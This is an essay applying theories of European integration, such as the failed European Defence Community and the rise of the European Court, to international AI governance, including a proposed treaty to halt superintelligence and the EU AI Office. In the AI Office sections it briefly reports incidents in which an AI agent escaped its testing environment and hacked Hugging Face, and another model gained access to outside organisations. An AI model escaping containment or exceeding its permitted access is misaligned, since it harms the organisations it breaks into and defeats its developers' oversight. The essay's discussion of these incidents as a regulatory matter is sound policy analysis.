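The American political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that separate states form a federation only when their politicians see a military or diplomatic threat, or an opportunity for expansion, that calls for a larger state. He thought economic benefits were not enough. According to Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of student notes on his 1975 restatement, he predicted that neither the European Economic Community nor the world would become a federation unless a significant threat appeared.

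Stepan (1999), in *Federalism and Democracy*, objected that many federations began in other ways. India, Belgium and Spain already had central governments, which gave power away to hold the country together, while the Red Army forced Georgia and its neighbours into the Soviet Union. This objection limits Riker's rule to voluntary unions of separate states, but an international AI institution would have to be one too. The bigger problem is that such unions are rare. Stepan's three examples, the United States, Switzerland and Australia, are a small sample for a general law.

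Riker's rule also does not explain why frightened states would federate rather than form an alliance, which would let them keep more of their sovereignty. They have a reason to federate only if they doubt that the alliance will hold.

*How Theories of State-building Explain the EU* (Kelemen and McNamara, 2017) uses the history of war to explain why the EU developed so unevenly. Rulers built up central power partly to fight wars and partly to profit from larger markets. The EU grew mainly out of the market motive, so it has extensive law but little capacity to enforce it. It created a currency without a common treasury and opened its internal borders before it could effectively guard its external ones. The published version of the argument, *State-building and the European Union* (McNamara and Kelemen, 2021), finds that political projects have centralised power most completely where both military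 and market pressures were present.

Western Europe faced a military threat in the 1950s, but an American-led alliance dealt with it, so the common institutions never came under that pressure. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2022) also calls the argument ahistorical because it neglects the period in which the EU was founded. Unlike medieval kings, who built states where there were none, the EU's founders had to work with governments that already had armies and tax offices.

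Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the theory. In *Bellicist integration*, Genschel (2022) found almost no centralisation in the first months of the war. EU institutions helped strengthen national powers instead, and he argues that military threats can block central capacity as well as build it. In *What drives contemporary political development*, Freudlsperger and Schimmelfennig point out that Sweden and Finland responded by applying to join NATO rather than asking for an EU army. They think financial and health emergencies have done more than war to expand the EU's powers.

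Hansen (2026), in *EU Integration After the Liberal International Order*, sees the security threat as a stronger cause of integration, citing coordinated arms deliveries and joint investment in the defence industry. But he relies mainly on changes in the language of three EU strategy documents, which are better evidence of how officials justify integration than of how much authority governments have handed over.

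### What the United States did, 1947–54

American governments had not always wanted a united Europe. During the Second World War, Secretary of State Cordell Hull worried that a European union might encourage closed economic blocs. By 1947 the US government was more afraid that a poor and divided Western Europe would fall under Soviet influence. That June, Secretary of State George Marshall offered money for reconstruction and asked the Europeans to draw up a joint programme. The United States provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952.

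The countries that received Marshall aid founded an organisation to coordinate the programme. Many American officials had hoped for something stronger, but the recipients kept their vetoes. The aid therefore led to a good deal of cooperation but very little integration.

American pressure over Germany did more to advance integration. France wanted to keep control of German heavy industry, while the United States wanted that industry to recover. In October 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, urged Robert Schuman to take the lead in bringing West Germany into Western Europe. Schuman announced the coal and steel plan in May 1950, just before meeting Acheson and the British foreign secretary in London. Without a plan of his own, he would probably have had to respond to an American one.

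The United States also made the plan safer for France. Under the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, members agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. American troops stayed in West Germany, where they would be in place if the Soviet Union attacked or Germany became dangerous again. Hansen recalls that the leading realists Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer saw this protection as the reason Europeans could concentrate on economic integration.

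Moravcsik, by contrast, gives geopolitics a secondary role. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because his account starts in 1955, when the American guarantee was already in place. The guarantee does not explain the terms of later bargains over farming or trade, but without it France would have taken a much greater risk in 1950.

### The European Defence Community

In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and Western governments feared a similar attack on divided Germany. By September the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe. The French government could not stop him, but it dreaded a new German army. On 24 October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army instead. *An Uncommon Community* (Dwan 1996) describes the proposal as a response to American pressure, modelled on the coal and steel plan.

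As the Alcide Project's *The European Defense Community* explains, Pleven first planned a force of 100,000 men in battalions of mixed nationalities, paid for from a common budget and under the democratic control of a European assembly. West Germany would supply soldiers without having an army of its own, while France would keep separate forces for its colonies.

The treaty the six governments signed on 27 May 1952 treated West Germany more equally. It also kept soldiers of one nationality together in division-sized units, because commanders doubted that mixed battalions could fight. A nine-member Commissariat would administer the force, under the military direction of NATO's American supreme commander.

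West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty, and Italy was ready to. French governments put off the vote for two years because their coalition parties disagreed. In December 1953 the new US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned of an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the project failed. But Time's *Strong Words* reports that he also promised to defend NATO members whatever happened, leaving only the position of American troops in doubt.

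The United States had also tied military aid to the treaty. According to a news report from the same month, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, French supporters of the treaty thought Dulles had done their cause great harm. His threat was hard to believe because a withdrawal would have damaged American security too. The threat also allowed opponents to present rejection as an act of independence.

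Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954, also had doubts about the EDC treaty. In August he asked the other five governments to make it less supranational, but they refused. Papers Past's *Reasons For Failure Of Brussels Talks* reports that he complained to the National Assembly of "a united bloc of five countries". According to CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*, he would not stake his government's survival on ratification.

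On 30 August the Assembly voted by 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended its consideration of the European Defence Community treaty. Time's *The Assassination* reports that Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France and his cabinet abstained, and that a former prime minister protested that neither Pleven nor Schuman, who had signed the treaty, had been allowed to speak.

### Why the Assembly refused

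The historian Mourlon-Druol lists the fading threat first among his reasons for the rejection. Stalin had died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea had stopped that July, so little remained of the fear that had produced the Pleven Plan. The timing supports him, but Belgium and Luxembourg completed ratification in the spring of 1954, although the threat had faded for them too. French governments had also begun delaying ratification in 1952, while Stalin was still alive and the fighting in Korea continued.

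Conditions within France must also have mattered. Gabr (2014), in *The Domestic and Ideational Sources of the European Defence Community's Defeat*, looks for the explanation in French party politics and French ideas about sovereignty and great-power status. The veteran politician Édouard Herriot told the Assembly that the Community would mean "the end of France". Gaullists opposed the treaty because it dissolved the national army, and Communists because it served the American side in the Cold War. The Socialists split almost evenly. Other deputies disliked joining an army that included German troops when Britain had stayed out.

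Weeks later, governments agreed that West Germany would join NATO with a national army. The same French Assembly narrowly approved this in December 1954, so fear of German soldiers cannot have been its whole objection. Britain had meanwhile promised to keep troops on the continent, which reassured some deputies, but the new arrangement also let France keep its own army.

American protection through NATO made it safe to pool coal and steel, but it also made a European army unnecessary. French deputies could reject the European Defence Community treaty knowing that the United States would keep defending France.

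### Core state powers and military AI

France was defending what Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs call core state powers, the military, police, fiscal and administrative powers by which a state rules. Their *Bellicist Integration* connects some of the deepest crises in European integration to these powers, from the one over the defence community to those of the 2010s and 2020s.

Governments hold on to core state powers for several reasons. A government that adopts a common product standard can still do everything else it did before, but one without soldiers or taxes can do very little. Exporters lobby for open markets, but hardly any company gains from a common army. Soldiers and money are also limited, so those that one country uses are not available to another, and voters care who controls them. Hoffmann's warning about high politics covers some of these powers, but core state powers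 include taxation and administration as well as defence.

Freudlsperger and Schimmelfennig observe that when the EU entered these fields, it mostly regulated what national governments did and created few forces or funds of its own. This suggests that a common body has a better chance of setting rules for national armies than of commanding an army of its own.

Most governments first treated AI as a commercial matter, but its military and police uses bring it closer to core state powers. A model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair its systems or help an army attack an enemy's. Governments can also use AI for surveillance. Both the Council of Europe convention and China's World AI Cooperation Organization exclude defence, as one would expect if governments were guarding these powers.

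That exemption is workable for rules on consumer products, but it would be much harder to maintain in a limit on compute, because the same chips can train civilian or military models. If inspectors had to stay out of military data centres, they could not rule out a secret training run. Letting them in would reveal part of a state's military capabilities.

Military importance alone does not rule out integration. Coal and steel were the raw materials of war in 1950, and Schuman wanted to pool them so that France and Germany could not fight each other again. Six states accepted this while their memories of the last war were fresh.

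The defence community had the same six members and the same American sponsor as the coal and steel community, so the two are unusually comparable. They differed in their powers and their timing. The coal and steel community's High Authority regulated an industry and did not command troops. The French Assembly also approved the coal and steel treaty in December 1951, during the Korean War, so fear of war may have helped it pass. But fear was even greater in 2022, and EU governments still did not create a common army. On balance, the kind of power being transferred seems to matter more than the timing.

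By this reasoning, AI chips could resemble steel as long as a common body only counted them and checked how their owners used them, but common control over the models that armed forces depend on would resemble the defence community.

### The proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence

The fullest published case for integration driven by a threat comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

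Under the proposal, states would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make small training runs more dangerous. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

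An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Neither could outvote the other, so they would not pool sovereignty at the start. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification, but the two powers would also verify compliance independently. Enforcement against outsiders would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and states could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

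The proposal would therefore take far more control over AI than any existing agreement, but national governments would keep much of the power to enforce it. This resembles what Genschel saw in the Ukraine war, where common institutions supported national powers without replacing them. It makes the proposal more realistic than a world government for AI, but also more dependent on continued agreement between the two governments.

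Scher and colleagues do not think the United States or China could succeed alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last a couple of years before the next competitor did. They admit that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. President Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026 suggests that this was still true a year later.

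### Which threat could unite rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that states could find the will to cooperate, as rivals have in wartime. Its examples include Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI finds it plausible that one superpower would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other would have enough doubt to hesitate. Its argument does not require both to be certain of the danger.

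MIRI's examples show that enemies can cooperate when they are frightened enough. They are weaker evidence of when this happens, because MIRI lists only coalitions that formed. Britain, France and the Soviet Union discussed an alliance against Germany in the summer of 1939 and failed to agree. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. A coalition against superintelligence would have to form before the attack, since in MIRI's view there might be no second chance.

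MIRI anticipates the objection that the threat from AI may not be clear, external or possible to defeat, and expects the danger to become clearer with time. That could happen, but experts still disagree. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is alarming for any technology, but a finance minister deciding whether to give up economic growth would also consider that most respondents thought the chance was lower.

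The threat also comes largely from inside the group. The United States and China would have to restrain companies they are proud of and armed forces they rely on, whereas members of a wartime coalition fight an outside enemy. Postwar Europe is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the coal and steel plan was also designed to contain a danger inside the group, namely German power. France could accept German recovery under that plan partly because American troops were in Europe in case the plan failed.

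An even greater problem could be that coalitions last only as long as their threat, as MIRI concedes. If a halt worked, no superintelligence would appear, and after ten quiet years many people would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. The fear behind the Pleven Plan faded in less than four years, though the Soviet army had not withdrawn. MIRI answers that members should use the time to solve the underlying safety problems, so that the halt can end. This would work only if researchers solved those problems before governments lost interest.

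Terrorists or criminals who use AI to make a biological weapon would serve better as a common enemy. They threaten both governments, and neither has to regard its own laboratories as the enemy. MIRI's list of coalitions includes the campaign against Islamic State, in which the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq. But such a threat justifies a narrower agreement. The superpowers could keep dangerous models away from everyone else and continue to build them, much as the nuclear powers kept their own weapons while trying to stop others from acquiring them. MIRI rejects this because it would not stop the race between the leading developers.

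A hostile state is the most familiar threat, and the one Riker's theory explains best. Fear of China could bring American allies together, and fear of dependence on both superpowers could do the same for Europe and other middle powers. Either fear would probably lead to more AI development, because a government that fears a rival wants to match its strength. Riker's second motive, the opportunity to gain power, also favours joint development over joint restraint. The response to the war in Ukraine suggests that even when a hostile state threatens them, many countries would turn to an existing alliance before they created a supranational body.

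The threats that governments recognise most easily are therefore the least suited to motivating a worldwide limit on AI. Misaligned AI is the only one of these threats that gives both superpowers a reason to stop, but it is also the hardest to demonstrate before it is too late.

### Who could sponsor an agreement

Webber (2019), in *Trends in European political (dis)integration*, offers a way to judge whether a state is acting as a sponsor, based on the work of the economist Charles Kindleberger. Kindleberger thought that a stable international system needs a leading state that plays the main part in setting the rules, pays more than its share of the costs, especially in a crisis, and persuades others to follow. He blamed the Great Depression on the absence of such a state, which arose because Britain was no longer able to lead and the United States was not yet willing to.

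Webber finds that Germany came close to this role after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when it led the EU in imposing sanctions and bore much of their cost. It did much less to keep Britain in the Union. Webber admits that his theory does not explain the euro crisis well. Integration deepened even though Germany imposed harsh terms, and the European Central Bank, a supranational body with money and legal powers, stabilised the eurozone. This was the only one of his four crises in which integration deepened, so his evidence is more useful for understanding how sponsors hold a union together than how they build one. The main example of a sponsor building a union is still the United States after 1947.

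AI diplomacy in 2026 looks rather like the 1930s as Kindleberger described them. The United States has the means to lead but refuses to. China has founded an organisation that offers benefits to its members, but neither the United States nor any EU member state has joined. Each country could sponsor a regime for its own partners, as the United States did for Western Europe during the Cold War. The two groups might each integrate quite far without limiting the race between the United States and China.

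Joint sponsorship, which the MIRI proposal amounts to, would be harder. Kindleberger doubted that two states could share leadership without deadlock. Webber replies that France and Germany did so in Europe for decades, but their relationship was exceptionally close, and they built it under the protection of a stronger ally. No third state could protect the United States and China from each other if one of them cheated. Middle powers could fund verification research or host inspectors, but they could not offer the guarantee that made France's risk tolerable in 1950.

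## Whether technical bodies can acquire political authority

The United States sponsored the European Coal and Steel Community, but no state has offered to do the same for a worldwide AI regime. Neofunctionalists would reply that an international institution can become powerful without a sponsor if governments give experts or judges a modest task and then lose control of how they carry it out. Most AI institutions are still modest and technical, so their future depends a good deal on whether this happens.

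Liberal intergovernmentalists doubt that technical bodies can acquire political authority. They expect officials and judges to do what governments want, or at least what governments will tolerate. Postfunctionalists accept that experts can gain authority quietly, but expect opposition once voters notice. In *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, Sandholtz and Stone Sweet state the neofunctionalist prediction in testable form: common institutions will regularly make decisions that go against what the strongest governments are known to want.

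Under any of the theories, a technical body can grow busier or receive new powers that governments chose to give it. Testing the theories against each other therefore requires cases in which a body makes a rule that governments had opposed, and the governments then obey it. The best-documented cases come from the European Court of Justice.

### How the European Court gained authority

The governments that signed the Treaty of Rome did not set out to create a powerful court, and the European Court's most important power looked like a technicality. A national judge who had to apply Community law could ask the European Court what that law meant, and a national court whose decisions nobody could appeal had to ask. The European Court interpreted the law, and the national judge used that interpretation to decide the case.

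In 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany and had to pay 8 per cent customs duty. The rate had been 3 per cent until the Netherlands reclassified the chemical, and the treaty forbade governments to raise duties on one another's goods. The company complained to a Dutch tribunal, which asked the European Court whether a private company could rely on the treaty. Belgium, West Germany and the Netherlands argued against the company. On 5 February 1963 the Court ruled for the company, holding that a clear and unconditional treaty provision can give individuals rights that national judges must protect. This doctrine is known as direct effect.

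Direct effect let individuals enforce the treaty, so any importer with a customs bill could start a case. Previously, enforcement had been up to the Commission and the other governments, which had political reasons to avoid a quarrel. The judges intended this change, and wrote that "the vigilance of individuals" would add to the existing supervision by the Commission and governments.

The next question was what a judge should do when a later national law contradicted the treaty. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised. He refused to pay a bill of 1,925 lire, then about three dollars, and argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty. Italy's Constitutional Court had recently held that the newer Italian law prevailed, and the Italian government told the European Court that the Milan judge was not entitled to refer the question to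 it. On 15 July 1964, in *Costa v ENEL*, the European Court held that Community law prevails over any conflicting national law, although the treaty contained no such clause. The Court did not strike down the nationalisation, so Italy had no order to defy.

Together, the two doctrines made national judges responsible for enforcing European law. A government can often ignore an international court with few consequences, but it has a much harder time ignoring its own country's judges, whose orders customs officers and tax collectors carry out every day. National courts took a long time to accept this role. Italy's Constitutional Court fully accepted supremacy only in 1984, and France's highest administrative court in 1989. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a European Court judgment on central bank bond purchases.

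Sandholtz and Stone Sweet stress that the Court established direct effect and supremacy without express authority in the treaty and against governments' declared opposition. It did so mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, when integration had supposedly stalled. This is the strongest evidence for neofunctionalism.

### Who helped the Court, and why

Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli's *Europe Before the Court* (1993), the classic neofunctionalist account of the European Court of Justice, argues that the Court gave people below the level of government a personal interest in its success, whether or not they wanted a united Europe. Importers won cases, lawyers gained a new field of practice, and lower judges gained the power to set aside national laws. The paper also argues that legal language protected the Court, because politicians found it hard to attack a technical interpretation without seeming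 to attack the rule of law.

Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell tested a related argument in 1998 with data on trade between member states, references from national judges and Community legislation. They found that trade led to litigation, which increased trade by removing national barriers and put pressure on governments to agree on common regulations to replace the national ones. Over time, trade influenced litigation less and the growing body of European rules influenced it more. The legal system had apparently begun to generate its own cases, since each new rule gave people something else to dispute.

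Stone Sweet is not a neutral judge of his own theory, but other researchers have confirmed parts of it. Carrubba and Murrah (2005) compared member states and also found that traders were using references to expand their business. The economists Pitarakis and Tridimas (2003) found that the legal system had increased trade within the Community, but they did not think this supported neofunctionalism. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet call that conclusion curious, but it is understandable, because governments had signed the treaty to trade more, and a Court that increased trade may have been doing what they wanted.

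Geoffrey Garrett argued in the 1990s that governments needed a court to fill the gaps in a treaty that could not foresee every dispute, and that the judges avoided rulings that France and Germany would refuse to accept. The *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979 shows how hard this is to test. West Germany had banned a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained too little alcohol. The Court ruled that a company may normally sell throughout the Community what it lawfully sells in one member state. West Germany lost the case, but its exporters had a great deal to gain from the principle.

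Sex equality law is harder for Garrett to explain. France and the United Kingdom had blocked proposed laws on pregnancy and occupational pensions in the Council, but the Court put the core of those proposals into effect by interpreting existing rules. It also applied internal market rules to health care, which governments had consistently opposed. But the pensions dispute partly supports Garrett. When a 1990 judgment exposed pension schemes to very large back payments, governments accepted the principle but attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited most claims to work done after the date of the judgment.

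Later statistical work has not settled the matter. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) found that the Court was more likely to rule for a government when other governments had filed arguments supporting it, which suggests that judges consider how governments might react. Stone Sweet and Brunell disputed this interpretation.

Karen Alter put more weight on the motives of national judges. In *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998), she argued that lower courts referred cases to the European Court of Justice to get around higher national courts. With a ruling from the European court, a lower judge could reach a result that a higher national court would otherwise have overturned. The highest courts resisted longest because they had the most authority to lose. Alter also thought that judges were building doctrine that would matter for decades, while ministers cared about how a case would hurt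 them before the next election. *Costa* fits her account well, since Italy lost on the legal principle but kept its nationalized power stations.

Her explanation is the most persuasive of these, and it is compatible with much of Burley and Mattli's. The Court had allies with interests of their own, as neofunctionalists say, but it also needed national judges to compete with one another and governments not to pay close attention. An AI treaty could not count on governments being so inattentive.

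### How governments lose control, and why they seldom regain it

Paul Pierson argued more generally in *The Path to European Integration* (1996) that governments may be fully in charge when they sign a treaty and still find years later that the institutions have developed in ways they would not have chosen. Officials and judges use whatever independence they have. Ministers care less about effects that will appear after they leave office. As common policies multiply, they affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. New governments also inherit commitments they might never have made.

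Equal pay law illustrates all of this. France already had equal pay laws in 1957, and it insisted on an equal pay clause in the treaty so that competitors could not undercut French manufacturers by paying women less. Governments then largely neglected the clause. In 1976 Gabrielle Defrenne, a former Belgian air stewardess, persuaded the Court to give it direct effect, and a clause added as a concession to French industry became the basis for a large body of sex equality law.

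Closing such a gap is hard. The institution resists, and companies and individuals who have arranged their affairs around its rules would lose money if governments abolished those rules. The voting rule matters most, because governments can overturn the Court's reading of a treaty only by amending the treaty, which requires all of them to agree. Suppose each government independently has a one in five chance of liking a given ruling. The chance that every government wants to reverse it is 26 per cent with six members, but less than 0.3 per cent with 27. Real governments do not decide independently, but unanimity still becomes harder as membership grows, so every enlargement has made the Court's rulings safer from reversal.

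The same reasoning does not apply to rules that governments can change by majority vote. Most EU law, including the AI Act, is ordinary legislation of this kind.

### Technical bodies that did not grow

Few technical bodies have gained political authority as the Court did. Schmitter described several other outcomes, which differ in what happens to a body's tasks and authority. Niemann and Schmitter define most of the terms in the table. "Retrenchment" comes from Schmitter's earlier work, and the European competition reform is only an approximate example of it.

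| Outcome | Tasks | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | Unchanged | Unchanged | The International Telecommunication Union |
| Spill-around | More, given to separate bodies | Stays with governments | The European Stability Mechanism, a eurozone rescue fund that governments run outside EU law |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Grows | The Maastricht Treaty let the European Court fine governments that ignore its judgments |
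| Retrenchment | Fewer | Grows | In 2004 the Commission left more competition cases to national authorities and gained stronger powers to investigate the rest |
| Spill-back | Fewer | Shrinks | Southern African governments suspended their regional court in 2010 |

The southern African court had some of the European Court's advantages, including that private individuals could bring cases. In 2008 it ruled that Zimbabwe had unlawfully seized land from white farmers. But Zimbabwe's High Court refused to enforce the judgment, and the region's governments first suspended the court and then agreed to limit it to disputes between states. Allowing individuals to sue was of little use without national judges willing to enforce the rulings.

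The International Telecommunication Union has survived since 1865 by keeping to technical work. European governments founded it so that telegraph lines could connect across borders, and it now coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits for nearly every country. Its radio rules are legally binding, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. In 2010 it called on Iran to stop interference with European satellite broadcasts and could do little more. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, many governments wanted to revise its telecommunications regulations in ways that others feared would extend them to the internet. Of 144 delegations, 89 signed the new text. The United States and the United Kingdom were among those that refused.

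The Union probably never needed more power to do its main job. A country that broadcasts on its neighbour's frequency usually spoils its own reception too, so most governments have reason to follow the frequency plan even without a court to enforce it. Moravcsik expects weak institutions for coordination problems of this kind. Agreeing on common methods for testing AI models is a similar problem, as long as nobody gains by passing a test dishonestly.

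### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments created the main technical network for AI testing in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, they agreed that their new AI safety institutes should work together. CFG, a European think tank, noted that each government could still decide how its institute should function. The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

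In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself a forum and chose four tasks: researching the risks of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, developing shared ways of interpreting the results, and involving countries at all levels of development. The statement gave the members discretion, saying that their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and that they would share results "as appropriate".

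In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measuring AI, with Britain as coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) highlights the removal of "safety". Both descriptions are fair. Members that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure what it does, so the narrower focus may have helped keep the United States in the network. It also moved the network further from deciding what developers may do.

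The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the guidance. It is meant for independent evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

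After two years the network has the same ten members, a narrower subject and no power over anyone. So far, this is a case of encapsulation. There are faint signs of the pressures neofunctionalists look for, since evaluators need common settings to compare results, and the same officials keep meeting to work them out. But some of the more sensitive cooperation is bilateral. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information on frontier risks, as well as plans to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and gives the network no new role.

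The network could still gain influence through its members' laws. The European Commission is a member and has the power to test models. If the Commission adopted the network's methods for compulsory tests, access to the European market could depend on them. The network's task would then affect people's livelihoods, as Haas thought spillover required. For now, American tests of models' hacking abilities, the kind most relevant to security, are voluntary. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed its framework in August, weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems.

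### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it began with the legal authority that the network lacks. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year and relied on what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Commission still prefers these talks and holds its formal powers in reserve.

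Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model in order to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

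The AI Office moved quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, and Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* counts over 30 recipients. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

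Two of those incidents led to the first real dispute over the Office's reach. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. A body without compulsory powers would have had to accept what it was given. So far, these are only requests for information, and Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes that the Commission has not published any finding against a developer.

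Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, a question Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A developer could argue that its agent was in a closed test and left by accident. The Commission could reply that the test was no longer closed once the agent had broken into another company's computers. If the Office imposed a fine and the developer challenged it, the European Court would have to decide.

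A broad ruling would let the Office supervise what happens inside laboratories before release, which is perhaps more than some governments intended. The Court's authority grew this way in the past, when it settled the meaning of an ambiguous text in a case that a private company had brought. A broad ruling would be strong evidence for neofunctionalism only if governments had argued against the broad reading and then accepted it.

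The way the Commission obtained its digital powers is weaker evidence. Heidebrecht (2025), in *Digital Policy as a Driver of Integration*, attributes them partly to spillover. Digital services cross borders, the Commission already had a role in the single market, and it presented common rules as the only practical solution. He finds the pattern clearer in platform regulation than in spending, as one would expect if governments are more reluctant to give up control over spending than over regulation. But he chose platform regulation as a case where the theory was especially likely to succeed, so its success there is unsurprising. Liberal intergovernmentalists can also easily explain the AI Office's powers, since governments voted for the AI Act.

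### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, showed how easily governments can revise such powers. It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will now apply from August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also added a ban, which applies from December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material.

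The amendments left the Office's powers over general-purpose models intact. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that the delay did not directly affect these powers. The final package apparently strengthened the Office, since McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* lists the centralisation of general-purpose AI enforcement among the changes. The Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

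Neofunctionalists assume that the Commission will consistently push for more integration, yet here it proposed to delay its own flagship law. The details fit their theory better, because national authorities would have enforced many of the postponed rules, while the Commission kept or gained control of the rules it enforces itself. Schmitter's "retrenchment" is the closest label, though the new ban does not fit it. The episode also supports Pierson's point about voting rules, since governments and the European Parliament rewrote part of the Act within two years of adopting it, which would have been harder with a treaty.

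A shortage of staff may limit the EU AI Office more than the law does. Before the Office's powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. If the Office depends on developers to explain their own systems, it will find it hard to contradict them.

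American pressure also limits the Office's authority, and Garrett's theory helps to explain why. The American government is the most powerful one affected by the Office's decisions. It cannot vote to change EU law, but it can threaten to restrict trade or access to technology. EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, an opinion article by three Bulgarian policy researchers, warns that simplification could become "quiet deregulation under transatlantic pressure". If the Office treats American developers more gently than the law requires, it will be deferring to a powerful government as Garrett predicted, although his theory was about EU member governments.

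### What expertise needs in order to become authority

The European Court's authority came from its jurisdiction, its litigants and its ties to national courts, not from its judges' superior knowledge of law. Its jurisdiction was compulsory, so a government could not avoid a case by refusing to take part. Private litigants brought it disputes that governments would have preferred to leave alone. National courts obeyed its rulings, which made defiance a domestic scandal instead of a diplomatic disagreement. Their obedience was probably the most important factor, as the fate of the southern African court suggests.

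The network of AI institutes, the UN's scientific panel, the Council of Europe convention and China's World AI Cooperation Organization all lack these features. More expertise would make them more useful, but European experience gives little reason to think it would give them power.

The AI Office has compulsory powers over any developer that sells in the EU, and it can rely on the Court and on national judges who already follow the Court's rulings. Its weak point is private enforcement. Individuals, businesses and whistleblowers can report violations to the Office, but it decides what to do with their complaints. The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, though a company hacked by an AI agent might still sue the developer in a national court for breaking the Act. In 2002 the Court let a fruit trader enforce EU quality standards against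 a competitor in a civil case, so a national judge would have some reason to refer the question to the Court. If the Court allowed such suits, victims, customers and rivals could all try to enforce the Act against developers.

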